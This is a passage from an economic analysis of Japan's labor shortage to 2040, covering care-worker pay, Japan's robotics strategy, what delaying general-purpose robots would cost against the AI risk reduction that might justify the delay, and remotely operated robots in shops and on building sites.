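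No study shows how many people a raise of ¥82,000, or 26 percent, would attract to care work. Tsuchiya estimated that a 14 percent raise in trucking brings in 10 percent more workers. If carers responded the same way, Japan would gain about 300,000 full-time equivalents, or about 70 percent of the 430,000 it is projected to need by 2040. Kondo's results suggest that the gain could be much smaller, and it would shrink further if other employers matched the raise.

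Paying the new carers at the higher rate would add about ¥1.7 trillion a year, bringing the plan's total cost to ¥3.5 trillion, or nearly ¥12 million for each extra carer. More than half of that would go to people who already work in care. Taxpayers would have to fund this, but it would not make the country as a whole poorer, because the money would pass from one group of residents to another. The country's loss would be whatever the 300,000 new carers would have produced in other jobs.

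### Two forecasts for 2040

That cost depends on how scarce workers are elsewhere, and forecasters disagree widely. Recruit Works Institute (2023), a research body, expects Japan to be 11 million workers short in 2040. The shortfall would be 25.3 percent of the workers needed in care, 24.2 percent in driving and 22 percent in construction. The reasoning, according to the magazine カレッジマネジメント (2023), is that the working-age population will fall by 11 million, but demand for everyday services will hold up because older people rely on them heavily. Nomura Research Institute, a consultancy, also puts the shortage at about 11 million.

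Japan's economy ministry expects no large overall labor shortage. In its revised forecast, *2040年の就業構造推計（改訂版）と人材需給ミスマッチを踏まえた取組について* (2026), the number of people in work falls from 67.1 million in 2022 to 63.0 million in 2040, but the main problem is that workers have the wrong jobs or skills.

| Type of work in 2040 | Workers needed | Workers available | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 10.4 million | 14.8 million | 4.4 million too many |
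| Factory production | 7.3 million | 5.3 million | 2.1 million too few |
| Other hands-on work, including care and building | 25.5 million | 25.0 million | 0.5 million too few |
| Professional and technical work | 18.7 million | 16.9 million | 1.8 million too few |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in method. In the model behind the ministry's forecast, which Fukao, Arai and colleagues describe in *Theoretical Model and Data for Projections of Japan’s Industrial Structure in 2040*, wages and prices adjust until markets balance, so a huge overall shortage can hardly occur. The forecast also assumes strong growth and ¥200 trillion a year of domestic investment by 2040.

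The forecast's details are shaky. The first version, reported in Xinhua's *Japan projects shortage of 3.26m workers in AI, robotics by 2040* (2025), projected a surplus of 2.1 million office workers, half the revised figure. The revised forecast also projects a surplus of 260,000 hands-on transport workers, while Misui projects a severe shortage of truck drivers in the same year.

The forecast already assumes that AI, robots and a better-trained workforce will do the work of about 2 million people, so it does not show that Japan could manage without robots. Losing all of that work would leave Japan 3 percent short of workers. Restraining general-purpose robots would lose only their share of it, which the ministry does not list separately.

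Recruit Works Institute has some evidence that Japan's labor shortage is more than the effect of a passing boom. Until about 2014, Japanese firms that were short of workers tended to be short of equipment too, as happens when business is good. Now they lack workers but not equipment, and the institute concludes that the shortage is concentrated in services where machines are poor substitutes for people. This pattern is consistent with both a real scarcity of labor and low pay in those services.

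### If AI takes over office work

Even without robots, AI could add to the supply of manual workers by reducing the need for office workers. The economy ministry also considers a case in which AI advances faster and Japan needs only 6.8 million office workers in 2040. If the supply of office workers did not change, about 8 million would be surplus. In the same case, demand for people who carry and load goods falls by about a third, from 2.0 million to 1.3 million. Demand for the health-service workers the ministry examines falls by less, from 610,000 to 520,000.

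Care has absorbed displaced workers before. When the financial crisis pushed unemployment from 4.1 percent in fiscal 2008 to 5.2 percent in fiscal 2009, care openings per applicant fell from 2.20 to 1.33. Carers' average pay did not rise in that time. Carers became easier to hire because other jobs had disappeared, although new government money for care wages may also have helped later in the year.

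If one in ten of the 4.4 million surplus office workers moved into care, they would fill about three-quarters of the projected gap of 570,000. But many of them will be far from the regions that are short of workers. The ministry forecasts a surplus of 1.9 million workers in Tokyo and its three neighboring prefectures, and a combined shortage of 1.25 million in Hokkaido, Tohoku and Kyushu. Some of the surplus workers will be too old or unfit to lift residents, and others may resist a large pay cut until their savings run out. If many office salaries disappear, the government will also lose some of the taxes and premiums that pay carers.

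Restraining robots would not stop AI from doing office work. If very capable AI arrives soon, the safety case for restraint will be more urgent, and aging economies will have more former office workers to fill the jobs that robots would have done. In that case, estimates based on today's vacancies would overstate the economic cost of restraint.

### Migrants, women, older people and retraining

Foreign carers are the fastest-growing source of labor. Japan had about 57,000 in 2023 and now has around 90,000, according to Unseen Japan's *Why Foreign Workers Have Become Essential to Japan’s Elderly Care System*. About 55,000 hold a specified-skills visa, which lets them change employers. Many move to big cities for better pay, and one operator in Okinawa lost four of the five workers it had trained. The government plans to admit up to 1.23 million people across all industries by fiscal 2028 under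 this visa and a new training program, but many candidates would rather go to Hong Kong or Taiwan.

The Japan Economic Foundation reports that women and people over 65 have replaced some of the younger men missing from construction and factories. By 2040, each percentage-point rise in the employment rate of women aged 15 to 64 would add about 300,000 workers, and each point for people aged 65 and over would add 400,000. But only a small share of them would go into care work, and the economy ministry's forecast already assumes that more people will work.

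| Source of carers | Assumption | Extra carers by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Migrants | Growth since 2023 continues at about 16,500 a year | 250,000 |
| Women and older people | Both employment rates rise 3 points, and care keeps its 3% share of workers | 67,000 |
| Retraining | 5% of surplus office workers move into care | 220,000 |

These numbers are illustrations, and only the first extends a measured trend. Retraining depends heavily on pay, since few people will train for care work if it pays much less than the job they lost. Care also still attracts few men. Even in Japan, which had the highest share in the OECD, men made up only 20 percent of carers in 2017 (Yamada and Ishii, 2021, *Aging and Wages of Long-term Care Workers*).

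A shortage of carers also takes workers out of other industries. In 2022, 106,000 people left their jobs because they could not combine work with caring for a parent, according to a government survey cited by The Japan News. Some people who move into care jobs would therefore free others to go back to work.

### Why care keeps getting more expensive

Even if Japan closed the pay gap this year, it would open again unless care fees kept rising. The economist William Baumol explained why in the 1960s. Suppose a factory worker makes ten kettles a day, a carer gives ten baths, and both earn ¥10,000, so each kettle or bath costs ¥1,000 in labor. Better machines then let the factory worker make 20 kettles, and their pay doubles to ¥20,000, so the labor in a kettle still costs ¥1,000. The carer still gives ten baths, but the care home must also pay ¥20,000 to keep them from leaving for the factory,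 which raises the labor cost of a bath to ¥2,000.

The country can afford the more expensive bath because it is making twice as many kettles, but some of the money earned from kettles has to go toward baths. In Japanese care, the government moves this money through taxes, premiums and fees. The economy ministry expects real wages to rise by 1.3 percent a year. If carers' pay kept pace from 2025, an hour of their work would cost 21 percent more by 2040, after inflation. Meeting the government's goal of saving 20 percent of care hours would offset that increase, but the single-task devices tested so far would save only about 3 percent.

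Factory robots would also affect hiring in care homes. If they made factories more productive and raised pay there, care homes would have to pay more to keep their staff. If they replaced factory workers instead, some of those workers might apply to care homes. Restraining factory robots could therefore make carers either easier or harder to hire.

### What pay could fix

Higher pay could probably fix much of the shortage in care. The 570,000 extra workers projected to be needed by 2040 are less than 1 percent of the people who will be working then, so a country could staff its nursing homes if it wanted to. It would have fewer workers in shops, restaurants and other services, but some of those jobs matter less. Pay can't fix the shortage in remote towns with few working-age people left, unless it is high enough to make carers move there.

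At Tsuchiya's ratio, trucking companies would have to raise pay by about 11 percent to cover Misui's projected shortfall of 7 percent in 2030. The 25 percent shortfall in 2040 would take a 47 percent raise, and more if care homes and builders competed for the same workers. By 2040, freight would be so expensive that customers would probably ship less.

Factories and farms have less room to raise pay, because their customers can buy imports. A Japanese factory that paid enough to fill every post might lose its orders to one abroad. Growers might plant less, as American growers of hand-picked crops did when they lost the braceros. In such cases, the vacancies disappear along with the output.

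If care, trucking and construction all raised pay at once, Japan would still have 4 million fewer people in work in 2040 than in 2022. Higher pay could draw some retired people and migrants into work, but it would mostly change which jobs went unfilled. General-purpose robots could increase the total work done. Without robots, the loss would fall partly on industries that would not have used them, because those industries would lose staff to ones that would have.

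## National estimates of the loss, and the risk reduction that would justify it

Japan's government is counting on robots for much of that extra work. Its AI Robotics Strategy calls for about ten million AI robots in Japanese workplaces by 2040, roughly one for every six people the economy ministry expects to be working then.

A May revision of Japan's AI robotics strategy added the total and raised the number of fields from 16 to 18. The industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, announced it on June 30, according to The Star's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots*. The total does not appear in the Cabinet Secretariat's *AIロボティクス戦略 概要*, which summarizes the March 2026 version, or in *AIロボティクス戦略とロードマップについて* (2026), a set of slides from the economy ministry, METI, dated April 30.

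### What the ten million robots would do

The government's roadmap sets targets for seven of the 18 fields, with building and civil engineering sharing one.

| Field | 2030 | 2040 | First tasks | Tasks from about 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-batch manufacturing | 160,000 | 2.21 million | Moving parts, welding, painting | Assembly, changing over machines |
| Warehouses and delivery | 80,000 | 1.60 million | Stacking pallets, picking cases | Picking mixed small items, packing |
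| Shops | 70,000 | 1.53 million | Shelving drinks, cleaning floors | Checkouts, cleaning equipment |
| Care | – | 700,000 | Serving meals, tidying rooms, keeping records | Lifting, bathing, toileting |
| Building and civil engineering | 30,000 | 620,000 | Surveying, carrying materials | Skilled trades |
| Security | 7,000 | 190,000 | Patrols, watching entrances | Under study |

These add up to 6.85 million robots in 2040. The other 3.15 million would have to come from 11 fields without published figures, including farming, hotels, hospitals and defense.

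Inspection, carrying and cleaning come first because even a slow, clumsy robot can be useful at them. In the roadmap, "finger work", such as pinching, kneading and fitting parts together, comes later, in about 2030. Most of the economic value is probably in those later tasks. A robot that brings lunch to a resident saves a carer a few minutes, while one that could also wash and dress the resident would save far more.

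Under the roadmap, the number of robots outside care, which has no target for 2030, would rise almost eighteenfold in ten years. Reaching ten million by 2040 would take about 700,000 new robots a year, twenty times the number of industrial robots that Japanese factories installed in 2025. The targets assume that the government can use all the policy resources it needs.

Japan's strategy acknowledges that robots spread less than the government had hoped after its 2015 and 2019 plans. Too few firms could fit robots into a customer's workplace, and makers never had enough orders to justify mass production. This time the government intends to create some of the demand itself. According to the Cabinet Secretariat's *AIロボティクス戦略に基づく主要政策パッケージ*, public bodies will be steady customers for robots in disaster response, construction, defense and research.

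Buying ten million robots at the D1's starting price of ¥5 million would also cost ¥50 trillion, before any replacements. Digital Today's *Japan to invest 100 trillion won in physical AI through 2040* relays a report that public and private investment in the whole field will total ¥10.5 trillion by 2040. That total may leave out what ordinary buyers spend on robots. If it includes that spending, the robots would have to cost about a fifth as much as a D1 to fit within it.

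Restraining general-purpose robots would not remove all ten million. The strategy excludes self-driving cars and drones, but its roadmap includes milking cows, welding and cleaning floors, which single-task machines already do. The line could be hard to draw, because the strategy aims to have the fields share AI models and parts.

### How many workers they could replace

Ten million robots would seem to nearly fill the shortage of 11 million workers that Recruit Works Institute forecasts for Japan in 2040. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Japan to Face Labor Shortage of 11 Million by 2040*, the forecast assumes the economy keeps growing at its present rate. Labor supply would then be 12 percent lower relative to demand than in 2020, and faster growth would widen the gap.

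The match holds only if each robot does the work of one full-time employee. How much it really does depends on how many hours it is busy, how fast it works, and how much time people spend setting it up, rescuing it and cleaning up after it. If a full-time employee works 2,000 hours a year, then:

full-time equivalents per robot = (busy hours × speed relative to a person − hours of human help) ÷ 2,000

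With invented but plausible figures, the same ten million robots could fill anywhere from a tenth to nine-tenths of the gap.

| | Weak robot | Moderate robot | Strong robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy hours a year | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Speed relative to a person | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Hours of human help | 300 | 400 | 400 |
| Full-time equivalents per robot | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Work done by ten million | 1 million | 3 million | 10 million |
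| Share of the 11 million | 9% | 27% | 91% |

The weak robot might serve meals in a care home, where it has little to do between mealtimes, while the strong one might move boxes in a warehouse that runs two shifts. Working hours matter as much as skill here. A shop that closes at night can use a robot overnight only for cleaning and restocking.

The economy ministry's forecast points to the lower end. The ministry expects AI, robots and training together to supply the work of 2 million people. Even if ten million robots did all of that work, each would do only 0.2 of a full-time job. The ministry may not have had the ten-million target in mind when it made the forecast, but the two figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that each robot would fill in for one missing worker.

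In care, if each robot did 0.3 of one person's work, 700,000 robots would do the work of 210,000 people, about the same as in the most ambitious care scenario above. At 0.1 each, they would do the work of 70,000.

Better data would quickly narrow the range of estimates, but few owners publish any. According to the roadmap, customers for security robots have no objective measure of the labor saved, such as how often a person has to step in.

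National totals don't show how the labor shortage varies by region. Recruit Works expects every prefecture except Tokyo to be short of workers, with northern Hokkaido short by 32 percent. A company can send robots there without having to persuade workers to move, though it will need a technician within reach.

### What a shrinking workforce does to growth

Losing workers reduces what a country can produce, but by less than one might expect. Economists use growth accounting to separate the contributions of labor, capital (buildings and machines) and productivity. A common version is:

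growth of output = growth of productivity + ⅓ × growth of capital + ⅔ × growth of labor

The fractions are roughly the shares of national income that go to owners of capital and to workers.

Suppose the workforce shrinks by 1 percent a year, about the rate the OECD projects for Japan's working-age population. If the amount of capital stays the same, output falls by 0.67 percent a year, so productivity has to grow by 0.67 percent a year to make up for it. If companies let their capital shrink along with their workforce, productivity has to grow by 1 percent a year.

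But Japan's population is shrinking too, by about 0.65 percent a year until 2040, so total output can fall a little without making the average person poorer.

| Goal | Productivity growth needed if capital stays the same | If capital shrinks with the workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Keep total output level | 0.67% a year | 1% a year |
| Keep output per person level | Almost none | 0.35% a year |

Those are modest rates, so a shrinking workforce alone would make Japan get richer more slowly, not make it poorer. The OECD estimates in its 2025 *Employment Outlook* that growth in output per person across its member countries will slow from 1 percent a year in 2006–2019 to 0.6 percent in 2024–2060 if productivity keeps growing as it did before. After 36 years at the slower rate, output per person would be about 13 percent lower than at the faster one.

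Ten million robots, each doing the work of 0.3 full-time workers, would add almost 5 percent to Japan's labor in 2040. Since labor has a weight of two-thirds, output would be about 3 percent higher. That would add 0.3 percentage points to annual growth during the 2030s, before subtracting the cost of the robots.

Graetz and Michaels (2018), in *Robots at Work*, compared 14 industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. Output per hour grew faster in industries that installed more robots, and Graetz and Michaels attribute about 0.36 percentage points of yearly productivity growth to robots. They found no clear fall in total hours worked, though less skilled workers' share of those hours fell. Nearly all the robots in their data were factory machines doing one task, and the gains got smaller as industries added more of them. The results show that robots can matter for national growth, but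 not how much general-purpose robots would add in care homes and shops.

Aging also encourages companies to automate. In *Demographics and Automation* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo found that differences in aging explain about 35 percent of the variation between countries in robot adoption. They argue that manufacturers turn to machines when there are fewer middle-aged workers, who do most of the manual work in factories. In *Secular Stagnation?* (2017), they found no sign that countries that aged faster after 1990 had slower growth in output per person.

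If that pattern continued, the OECD's estimate would be too pessimistic, because it takes productivity growth as given. But the pattern comes from a time when manufacturers could buy robots for much of their work. In an aging country, a growing share of the work is in care and other services, where single-task machines have done far less. Restraining general-purpose robots would therefore leave factories mostly able to automate in response to aging, but would prevent part of that automation in services.

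### The cost of a five- or ten-year delay

A ¥5 million robot that lasts five years and needs ¥500,000 a year of upkeep costs ¥1.5 million a year. In Japan, employing a carer costs about ¥4.3 million a year and employing a heavy-truck driver about ¥5.7 million, including social insurance, so ¥5 million is a reasonable value for a year of such work done full-time. The robot therefore has to do 30% of a full-time job to break even.

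Suppose that by the 2030s a robot's price falls to ¥3 million and its upkeep to ¥400,000 a year, for a total cost of ¥1 million a year. The robot would then have to do 0.2 of a job to break even, which is the highest figure that seems consistent with the economy ministry's forecast. A robot that did only 0.1 of a job would lose its owner ¥500,000 a year. Keeping such robots off the market would save money, most of it probably the government's, since few people would buy one without a subsidy.

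The true lower limit for the cost of restraint is therefore zero. The three cases below all assume that the robots are worth buying.

| Assumption for 2040, without restraint | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI robots in use | 4 million | 5 million | 10 million |
| Share that are general-purpose | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Full-time equivalents per robot | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Yearly gain per robot after its costs | ¥0.5 million | ¥1.5 million | ¥4 million |
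| Share of the gain that other machines and methods could replace | One-half | One-third | One-quarter |
| Yearly gain lost without general-purpose robots | ¥0.5 trillion | ¥3 trillion | ¥24 trillion |

In the middle case, 3 million general-purpose robots each produce a gain of ¥1.5 million, or ¥4.5 trillion in total. Other measures, such as lifting aids, conveyor belts and better-run shifts, could have provided a third of that, which leaves ¥3 trillion.

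All three cases assume that anyone a robot replaces finds another job worth as much. If some stop working instead, the gain is smaller. The cases also leave out care that robots would provide and nobody else would, which may be worth more to a resident than the ¥5 million it costs to hire someone.

The loss from a delay depends on when the yearly gains would arrive. The assumption here is that they start from zero in 2030, rise evenly until 2040 and then stay level, and that a delay pushes the whole timetable back. With a five-year delay, Japan's yearly loss grows to half of the full gain by 2035, stays there until 2040 and falls to zero by 2045. With a ten-year delay, the yearly loss grows to the full gain by 2040 and falls to zero by 2050.

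| Trillions of yen | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year delay, average per year, 2030–45 | 0.17 | 1 | 8 |
| Five-year delay, worst years | 0.25 | 1.5 | 12 |
| Five-year delay, total | 2.5 | 15 | 120 |
| Ten-year delay, average per year, 2030–50 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 12 |
| Ten-year delay, worst year | 0.5 | 3 | 24 |
| Ten-year delay, total | 5 | 30 | 240 |

Japan's economy produces roughly ¥650 trillion a year, so the average yearly loss is less than 0.05 percent of output in the low case, around 0.2 percent in the middle case, and between 1 and 2 percent in the high case. The high case requires the government to hit a target that its previous plans never came close to, and each robot to do a full-time job. It is still not absurd, because a gain of ¥24 trillion is 3.7 percent of output, about what Graetz and Michaels' 0.36 percentage points of growth a year would add over ten years.

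The costs could be higher still if robots kept improving after 2040. If they multiplied as fast as Binder or Davidson and Hadshar think possible, a ten-year delay could cost more than Japan's present output. But under those conditions AI might also no longer depend on people, so the danger would grow along with the cost.

Nobody has set comparable targets for Germany or Korea, but Japan's middle case gives a rough idea of the scale. Its gain of ¥3 trillion is about $300 per worker. At the same rate, a year without the robots would cost Germany about $14 billion and Korea about $9 billion. China has far more workers, but each robot is less valuable there because pay is lower.

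### What market forecasts leave out

Forecasts of the robot market are much larger. The strategy puts the world market for multipurpose robots at about ¥60 trillion in 2040 and sets a target of ¥20 trillion for Japanese companies. The forecast comes from the consultancy McKinsey, which METI credits for its chart of the market. Goldman Sachs forecast in 2024 that sales of humanoids would reach $38 billion in 2035, and Morgan Stanley forecast in 2025 that they would bring in $5 trillion a year by 2050. Both banks earn money from investors' interest in new industries, and forecasts this far apart are a poor guide to what will happen.

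The loss from restraining robot sales is only the profit beyond what the same engineers and factories could earn in another business. Even an accurate sales forecast would not measure this loss, because buyers would otherwise spend the money on something else. If the extra profit were 10 percent of sales, ¥20 trillion of annual sales would be worth ¥2 trillion a year to Japan. Japan would lose this only if restraint covered making robots for export as well as using them at home.

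The sales target is also ambitious. Japanese companies had about two-thirds of the world market for industrial robots in 2022 but only 12 percent of the market for service robots, according to METI. The strategy aims for more than 30 percent of a market that looks more like the one for service robots.

### Pensions and care insurance

Japan collects about a third of its GDP in taxes and social insurance premiums. In the middle case, general-purpose robots could therefore bring the government up to ¥1 trillion a year in extra revenue by 2040, which it would lose if restraint kept them out.

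How much the government collects depends on who gets the income. Japan's pension scheme for employees collects premiums equal to 18.3 percent of their pay, half of which employers pay. The scheme loses nothing if a robot fills a vacancy that no one would have taken, but if the robot replaces someone earning ¥4 million a year who then retires early, the scheme loses about ¥730,000 a year in premiums and may start paying a pension sooner. The robot's owner pays tax on any extra profit, but that tax does not go into the pension fund.

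Japan already adjusts pensions to the number of people paying for them. When there are fewer contributors, pensions rise more slowly than wages or prices, so retired people bear part of the cost of a shrinking workforce. If robots raised productivity and pay, premiums would go up, but so would the pensions of people who retired later. The public finances would therefore gain less than the economy as a whole.

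Even a large number of care robots would save care insurance only a small part of the roughly ¥12 trillion it spends a year. If 700,000 robots each did 0.3 of a job and cost ¥1 million a year, they would save ¥350 billion a year after their own costs, or about 3 percent of that spending. If each did only 0.1 of a job, care would cost ¥350 billion more. Any saving would reach taxpayers and premium payers only if the government cut the fees paid to care providers.

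General-purpose robots are therefore unlikely to fix an aging country's finances unless their effect is close to the high case. Delaying them would slightly increase the pressure on pensions and care insurance, but raising the employment rate of older people would relieve some of that pressure without robots.

### How much risk reduction would justify the cost

To decide whether a delay is worth its price, one can work out how much safer it would have to make people:

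required risk reduction = total cost ÷ value placed on avoiding catastrophe

The result is the reduction in the probability of catastrophe needed to justify a delay. If it is 0.1 percentage points, a delay that lowers the risk from 5 percent to 4.9 percent is just worth its cost.

The value of reducing the risk is hard to estimate. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones suggests two ways to think about it.

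One approach starts from the value of a statistical life, which economists estimate from what people pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their risk of death. American estimates are around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than a year's output per person. Scaling the American figure to Japanese incomes gives about ¥600 million per life, or ¥72,000 trillion for 120 million people.

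The other starts from the COVID-19 pandemic. Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of a year's output to deal with a roughly 0.3 percent risk of death. At that rate, avoiding the certain death of everyone would be worth about 13 years of output, or ¥8,700 trillion for Japan. This is much lower than the first figure, perhaps because most of the people at risk were old, or because no one chose the 4 percent by weighing it against lives.

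The costs and the danger would both occur mostly in the 2030s and 2040s, so discounting would shrink them by a similar proportion, and leaving it out hardly affects their ratio.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Five years | Ten years |
| Total cost | ¥2.5 trillion | ¥240 trillion |
| Value of avoiding catastrophe | ¥72,000 trillion | ¥8,700 trillion |
| Required risk reduction | 0.0035 points | 2.8 points |
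| As a chance | 1 in 29,000 | 1 in 36 |

Using the higher value of life, a five-year delay at the middle cost of ¥15 trillion would need to reduce the risk by 0.02 percentage points, or about 1 in 5,000, to be justified.

Jones uses his own model to estimate how much it is worth spending to reduce AI risk. He assumes that spending can remove only part of the risk and that each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. In most of the cases he considers, it is worth spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year, even if only people alive today count. For Japan, 1 percent would be about ¥6.5 trillion a year, several times the middle estimate of what either delay would cost.

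Jones's result concerns spending on making AI safer, so it does not necessarily support restraint. Restraint reduces what people produce, and it could cost 1 percent of GDP without making AI any safer.

### Doubts about the probabilities

Estimates of the risk differ more than tenfold. When Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the median answer was a 5 percent chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of control. In a forecasting tournament whose results the Forecasting Research Institute published the same year, the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting world events) gave AI a 0.38 percent chance of causing extinction by 2100. The two groups answered different questions, and both answered before the last three years of advances in AI.

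Restraining robots could remove only part of that risk. As an illustration, suppose that:

- a quarter of the danger depends on AI having robots that let it do without people;
- a delay, and the safety research done in the meantime, removes a tenth of that quarter.

A 5 percent risk would then fall by 5 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.125 percentage points. That would justify the five-year delay at the low or middle estimate of its cost, but it is far too small to justify the delay at the high estimate. A 0.38 percent risk would fall by about 0.01 percentage points, which would justify the delay only at the low estimate.

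The quarter and the tenth are guesses, and no one has data that could replace them. Someone who thinks an AI would more likely use a pathogen than a robot army might lower the quarter to a twentieth. Restraining robots in care homes and shops should reduce the risk even less, since few of them could work in AI's supply chain.

A delay could also increase the risk, if Sterri and Skjelbred are right that a ban only lets more powerful systems accumulate until they are suddenly released. In that case, even a small economic loss would not be justified.

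### Counting future generations

Both values above count only people alive today, but extinction would also prevent any later generations from being born. Counting one future generation of the same size would double the value and halve the required risk reduction. Counting thousands would make the required reduction so small that almost any delay would be justified if it lowered the risk at all.

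At that point the formula is little help, because it would justify nearly every policy with some chance of reducing the risk, including policies that conflict with each other, almost regardless of their economic cost. People who give great weight to future generations therefore still have to compare restraint with other ways of reducing the same risk.

Valuing years of life instead of lives, however, would lower the total by perhaps a fifth. Economists estimate the value of a life from workers' choices, and Japan's population will be so old by 2040 that the average person will have fewer years left to lose than those workers.

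Robots and AI might also save lives, for example by preventing falls on building sites or speeding up medical research. In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones shows that if AI only makes people richer, all but the most risk-tolerant should accept very little danger of extinction, because extra income matters less as people get richer. People should accept considerably more danger if AI also lets them live much longer.

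### If one country acts alone

The illustration above assumes that all the main robot-using countries delay together. Each country then bears its own costs and protects its own people, so the calculation gives similar results for all of them.

Suppose instead that Japan acts alone and would have had 5 percent of the world's general-purpose robots. If the risk reduction is proportional to that share, it falls from 0.125 points to about 0.006. That still exceeds the 0.0035 points required in the low case but is less than a third of what the middle case requires. With the superforecasters' estimate, the reduction would be too small to justify even the low-case cost.

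A proportional reduction is probably generous, since the robots Japan gave up could end up in other countries. But a smaller risk would protect everyone, and the world has nearly 70 people for every one in Japan. A Japanese voter who cared about all of them equally would need a reduction only about a seventieth as large to justify the loss, though few governments make decisions that way.

Japan could also spend the money on safety research. The Star reports that the government may provide up to $6.1 billion, or about ¥1 trillion, over five years for a homegrown AI model. A five-year delay would cost fifteen times as much at the middle estimate. Safety researchers might be unable to spend ¥15 trillion well, but restraint would have to improve safety more than spending whatever part of it they could use.

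## Remotely operated robots in Japanese shops and on building sites

Economies would lose much less from a law requiring human operators than from a ban if shops and care homes could still get most of the labor they wanted from robots. In teleoperation, a person controls a robot from a distance, either all the time or only when the robot fails. Japanese companies already use teleoperation in enough places to show roughly how much labor it saves, but it is more doubtful whether it also keeps people in control.

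The idea of having workers abroad operate robots remotely predates the robots now in Japanese shops. MIT Technology Review's *The Avatar Economy* (2012) asked whether a low-wage foreign worker could steer a robot through landscaping, an $8-an-hour job too varied for any robot to do alone. In 2019 the Tokyo Metropolitan Government, describing the plans of the Tokyo startup Telexistence, imagined convenience stores that stayed open around the clock because their robots had operators in several time zones. Telexistence's robots now restock drinks in more than 300 stores.

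### The shelf-stocking robot

The robot is an arm that slides along a track in the chilled room behind the drinks shelves. According to a 2022 explanation from NVIDIA, which supplies its chips, cameras scan the shelves, and AI models identify each drink and find the gaps. The software uses past sales to decide which gap to fill first, then guides the arm as it picks up a bottle and places it between the others. Another model detects drinks that have toppled or fallen off the shelf.

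When that happens, an operator puts on a virtual-reality headset and uses hand controls to move the arm until the can is out of the way. The software then resumes, and the store's staff can keep working. The robot has only one job, so a restraint on general-purpose robots would probably exempt it. A robot that did many jobs would presumably get stuck more often.

The store chain FamilyMart pays a monthly fee that covers the robot, its maintenance and the remote operators, according to the South China Morning Post. Telexistence says each robot replaces one to three hours of human work per store per day.

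### Sixty operators in Manila

The operators work in Manila for Astro Robotics. Most of what is known about them comes from a Rest of World article, which Holistic News' *AI Is Taking Cashier Jobs* summarizes. About 60 people watch the robots day and night. The robots run without help 96 percent of the time. An operator supervises up to 50 robots and steps in about 50 times per eight-hour shift, for up to five minutes each time.

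Those numbers are inconsistent. If 50 robots ran all day and each needed help 4 percent of the time, they would occupy two operators full time. Fifty rescues of five minutes each would occupy one operator for about half a shift, which is only 1 percent of the robots' combined time. Perhaps many of the robots are idle for much of the day, or the 4 percent is a share of drinks rather than of time.

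The size of the staff is a better guide to the labor saved. If the 60 people are the entire staff and each works 40 hours a week, they work 2,400 hours a week for about 300 robots, or 1.1 hours per robot per day. Subtracting that from the one to three hours a store saves leaves a net saving of about zero to two hours. At the low end, the robots only move the work to Manila, which still helps Japan because Japan is the country short of workers.

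Operators earn $250 to $315 a month, about as much as call-center staff, according to Outsource Accelerator's *Filipinos steer Japan's robots as AI jobs move offshore*. The top figure is about $1.80 or ¥280 an hour. SoraNews24's *Convenience store robot pilots wanted wages start at 1450 yen per hour* (2022) reported an advert for robot pilots in Japan that offered five times as much. If operators and store workers both earned that wage, 1.1 hours of an operator's time would cost more than an hour of a store worker's. A robot that saves a store only an hour a day therefore depends on cheap foreign labor to be worth having.

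Operators wearing headsets can also get a form of motion sickness. Rowel Atienza, a professor at the University of the Philippines, told Rest of World that repeatedly switching between the office and a virtual back room is exhausting and could cause accidents.

### How many robots one person can cover

The intervention rate, r, is the share of a robot's running time when an operator has to take over. If r is 0.2, an operator has to control each robot for 12 minutes of every hour, so one operator can cover at most five robots. In general, the limit is 1/r.

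In practice operators cover fewer, because several robots can get stuck at once. Suppose that robots get stuck independently, and that the owner wants the robots needing help to outnumber the operators no more than 5 percent of the time. One operator could then cover only nine robots at r = 0.04, although the limit is 25. Eighteen operators sharing 300 robots could cover about 17 each, because a busy moment in one store usually coincides with a quiet one in another.

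| Intervention rate | Limit on robots per operator | One operator alone | Operators sharing 300 robots | Work saved per hour a robot runs, at human speed | At half human speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 hours |
| 0.2 | 5 | 2 | 4.2 | 0.76 hours | 0.26 hours |
| 0.04 | 25 | 9 | 17 | 0.94 hours | 0.44 hours |

The last two columns subtract the operators' time, assuming the operators share the robots. Cutting the intervention rate from 1 to 0.2 saves 45 minutes of work for every hour a robot runs. Cutting it again to 0.04 saves only another 11 minutes. An aging country could therefore get most of the labor savings from robots that still need a lot of help, as long as the robots work fairly quickly.

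Home robots will make these numbers harder to sustain because their owners want chores done at the same time of day. 1X Technologies, a Californian company, has 10,000 preorders for its NEO humanoid and planned to ship the first later in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The robot puppeteers of Silicon Valley* (2026). 1X has said its staff can steer NEO remotely through chores it has not yet learned. If 5,000 NEOs were clearing up after dinner at once and needed help a fifth of the time, 1X would need at least 1,000 operators on duty, and most of them would have little to do by midnight.

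### When a person steers all the time

Teleoperation can help even at r = 1, where it saves no working time directly. Japanese contractors have steered excavators and dump trucks remotely since the 1990s, when they cleared debris below the volcano Mount Unzen. In 2024 the railway company JR West began using a large two-armed machine to maintain overhead lines. Its operator sits in a truck's cab and sees through the machine's cameras, so nobody has to climb up beside the wires.

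Such machines keep people out of danger, which may make the jobs easier to fill. They could also reduce the time operators spend travelling and waiting. Suppose, with invented figures, that an excavator operator spends five hours of a ten-hour day digging and the other five driving between sites or waiting for other trades. Working from an office, the same person could spend the other five hours digging at a second site. That would double the amount of digging without AI or the kind of automation used at the Naruse dam.

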